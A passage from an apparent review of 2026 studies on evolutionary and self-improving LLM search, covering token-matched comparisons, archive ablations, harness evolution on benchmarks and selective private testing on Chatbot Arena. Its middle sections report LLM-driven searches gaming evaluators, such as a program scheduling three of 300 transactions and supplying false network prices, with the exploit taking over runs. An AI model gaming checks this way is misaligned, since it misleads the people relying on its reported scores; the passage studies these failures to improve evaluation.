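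The results also depend on the model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, evolution again led by much more on the Heilbronn problem (17 to 26 per cent) than on circle packing (1 to 7 per cent). With Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Oved and colleagues tried only on the three systems tasks, it led by 53 to 59 per cent on the cloud task, 15 to 25 per cent on transactions and 6 to 15 per cent on serving requests. Their conclusion that the advantage largely vanishes is therefore too broad, though it holds for most tasks with their main model.

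### Revising without an archive

Unlike evolution, independent sampling neither revises programs nor keeps an archive. In *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of revision and archiving in a preregistered comparison on 40 programming-contest problems, giving each method Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 600,000 tokens per problem. Their version of ShinkaEvolve, an archive-based search, scored 1,402 points, about the same as independent sampling's 1,426. A simpler method, which started several programs from scratch and revised each one using its test results, scored 1,560.

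The archive-based search tested only 27 programs per problem because its prompts were long, while sampling tested 96 and the simple method 54. It also gained less from each program it tested, so prompt length was only part of the explanation. Given twice as many tokens, it still finished 108 points behind FlashEvolve, another archive-free method that Xu and colleagues designed.

These results fit those of Gupta and colleagues, who found no reliable benefit from adding islands and archives to a greedy search. The results suggest that revising a program in response to feedback is worthwhile, but that showing the model many archived programs often isn't. However, Xu and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve at its default settings, and careful tuning might have narrowed the gap.

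### An exploit that took over a run

Before the audit, the largest lead in Oved and colleagues' data was on transaction scheduling, where a program had to order 300 database transactions for the highest throughput. The best program from a method called AdaEvolve scored 5.06 times as high as the best sampled program. The AdaEvolve program had scheduled only three of the 300 transactions, but the evaluator accepted it. When Oved and colleagues counted only programs that scheduled every transaction, the ratio fell to 1.02.

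Only three of the 120 runs on this task ended with the exploit. But researchers often report the best of many runs, and at that rate the best of 40 would be the exploit 64 per cent of the time. Accounting for token use didn't help, because the search had found the exploit early and with few tokens.

In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all programs in the run had the score it produced. Three of the 120 runs were affected, and each run had 200 tries, which implies roughly one discovery in 8,000 tries. At that rate, nearly all of the 69 must have inherited the exploit from a parent or copied it from a program in the prompt. This is much stronger evidence of a takeover than the long cache run in the case reports, which showed only that an exploit had reached first place.

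Oved and colleagues don't report counts for each generation, so their results can't be used to test the takeover arithmetic. In all three affected runs, however, the exploit filled the top of the archive, and they had to drop those runs from the comparison.

Rerunning a program doesn't always expose an exploit. On the cloud task, some programs supplied false prices for the network links, and the simulator used those prices to calculate their costs, so a second run gave the same false total. Oved and colleagues caught these programs only by comparing their prices with those of the real network. One of them had been the best result for its method, and removing it cut that method's lead from 8 to 5 per cent.

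The table gives failure rates, which case reports can't, because every run on a task used the same evaluator. Up to 18 per cent of winning programs failed the check, depending on the task. None failed on the two mathematical tasks, whose evaluators checked that the output was valid. On the request-serving task, the failing programs answered as few as 2 per cent of the requests. These rates apply only to these evaluators, but they suggest that evaluator quality matters a great deal.

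### Abilities gained and lost

An agent's average score can rise even as it starts failing tasks it used to solve. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used four evolutionary methods to improve two harnesses on two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and one about banking customer service. The underlying model was always GPT-5.4. They tested each of the 16 evolved harnesses and its starting version eight times on every task.

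The average success rate rose for 11 of the 16 harnesses. Each of the 16 solved some tasks that the original never solved in eight attempts, but failed at some that the original had solved at least once. One harness improved its success rate by 5.2 points while gaining 13 tasks and losing 10.

Some of these changes are due to chance. An agent that solves a task one time in ten has a 57 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. If Wang and colleagues had tested the same harness twice, the two tests would have disagreed on such a task about half the time. It is therefore unsurprising that every harness lost some tasks, and the number of lost tasks overstates how many abilities evolution destroyed.

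Wang and colleagues tested the harnesses evolved on banking tasks with a broader customer-service benchmark, and those evolved on Terminal-Bench with another set of coding tasks. Averaged over all 16 harnesses, the success rate had risen by 2.0 points on the original benchmark, and by roughly 1.6 points on the tasks there that the search never used. On the new benchmarks, it fell by 0.1 points. The gains were therefore specific to the original benchmark, though they did not come mainly from overfitting to particular questions.

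The results behind this average differed between the two harnesses. All four evolved versions of MiniSWE, which lets the search edit its source code, improved on the new customer-service tasks by 0.8 to 2.7 points and declined on the new coding tasks by 0.2 to 2.3. The share of tasks solved at least once, however, fell slightly for seven of the eight evolved versions on customer service and rose for seven of the eight on coding, by as much as 8 points. A designer who cares about occasional success on hard tasks could therefore reach a different verdict from one who needs a reliable agent.

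Eight of the 11 harnesses with a higher success rate also cost more per attempt, though some needed fewer attempts to solve the same share of tasks.

An acceptance rule that protects earlier abilities, like DarwinX's preserve-and-extend rule, can discard the best harness. Wang and colleagues tested a similar rule on the variants that the 16 searches had already produced. The searches' own rules had kept the best available harness in 15 of 16 cases, but this stricter rule kept it in only six. The stricter rule also kept fewer variants, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.

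Wang and colleagues also designed a method, AGE, in response to their findings. It lost fewer tasks than the method it modified in three of four settings and the same number in the fourth. They developed it after studying the same benchmarks, though, so it needs testing on others.

### Private testing on a public leaderboard

People can produce the same selection effects without an evolutionary program. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data from 2 million such comparisons and found that some companies had tested many versions of a model privately and then published the score of only one. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4.

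Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names to see how much luck could contribute. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which runs the site, objected to several of the claims. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the scores of the identical copies have overlapping margins of error, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but a company can benefit from picking the top score because of such noise. The margins of about 20 points imply a standard error of nearly 11. If all 27 of Meta's versions had been equally good and had margins of that size, the top score would have been about 21 points too high on average.

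The two sides disagree most about how long such an advantage lasts. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points, although elsewhere their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from testing only ten. LMArena replies that the size of this effect depends on a spread of scores that the researchers chose. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the effect shrinks towards zero as new visitors vote on the published model.

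LMArena is right that new votes remove luck, as fresh test questions would, but they don't remove specialisation, because a version picked for pleasing the site's visitors will go on pleasing them. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena objects that a language model judges that benchmark, so the result may not apply to human voters.

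LMArena also says that its testing policy has been public since March 2024 and is open to every developer. The programmer Simon Willison found its initial reply disappointing because it didn't address the main complaint, that companies could publish only their highest score. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since LMArena is defending its own policy and some of the paper's authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

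Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every private score and limit each company to testing, for example, three versions at a time. If a company tested more than ten versions in parallel, LMArena plans to mark the model's score as provisional until the model has received 2,000 new votes. Waiting for new votes would remove most of the effect of luck. Publishing all the scores would also let readers see how heavily a company had selected among its versions.

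### Which results get an audit

Zeng and colleagues deliberately audited the largest gains they could find. This is also selection on an imperfect score, because a flaw in the marking is one of the easiest ways to get a very large gain. The proportion of gains that disappeared is therefore probably higher than it would be for ordinary results. In nine papers they surveyed, the median gain over an unoptimised agent was 9.3 points, and their audit doesn't show how much of a typical gain is real.

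Audits also depend on access to prompts, programs and logs. Zeng and colleagues relied partly on prompts and skills that other teams had released. Oved and colleagues had a log of every program in their own runs of open systems, but still couldn't rerun seven of the 120 winners on the cloud task. Outsiders can't examine a full run if a company publishes only its best program. Teams that release their logs may also be more careful than others, in which case audits would understate the problem elsewhere.

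Auditing papers by reading them, instead of rerunning their searches, avoids some of this bias. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) examined every eligible study in a fixed literature search, including 90 that described their systems as recursively self-improving. Sixty per cent reported a test on tasks not used for selection, and 22 per cent tested the results of two or more complete reruns. In a random sample that a person coded independently, the figures were 45 and 14 per cent. Of 26 studies claiming that the system had become better at improving itself, only four compared earlier and later versions of the improvement procedure from the same starting point and with the same budget.

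When a paper omits a test, readers can't tell whether its result is right. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* cites another methods audit, by Arce (2026). According to the audit's title, most of 41 papers on self-improving agents fail at least two "evaluation traps". None of the 178 results in Zeng and colleagues' survey had an error bar, and only six were averages over several evolution runs.

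Better records would make some of these checks much easier. Oved and colleagues had to rerun programs to find out how many transactions each had scheduled, because the logs held only the score. They recommend that searches store one extra number for each program, the share of the task it completed.
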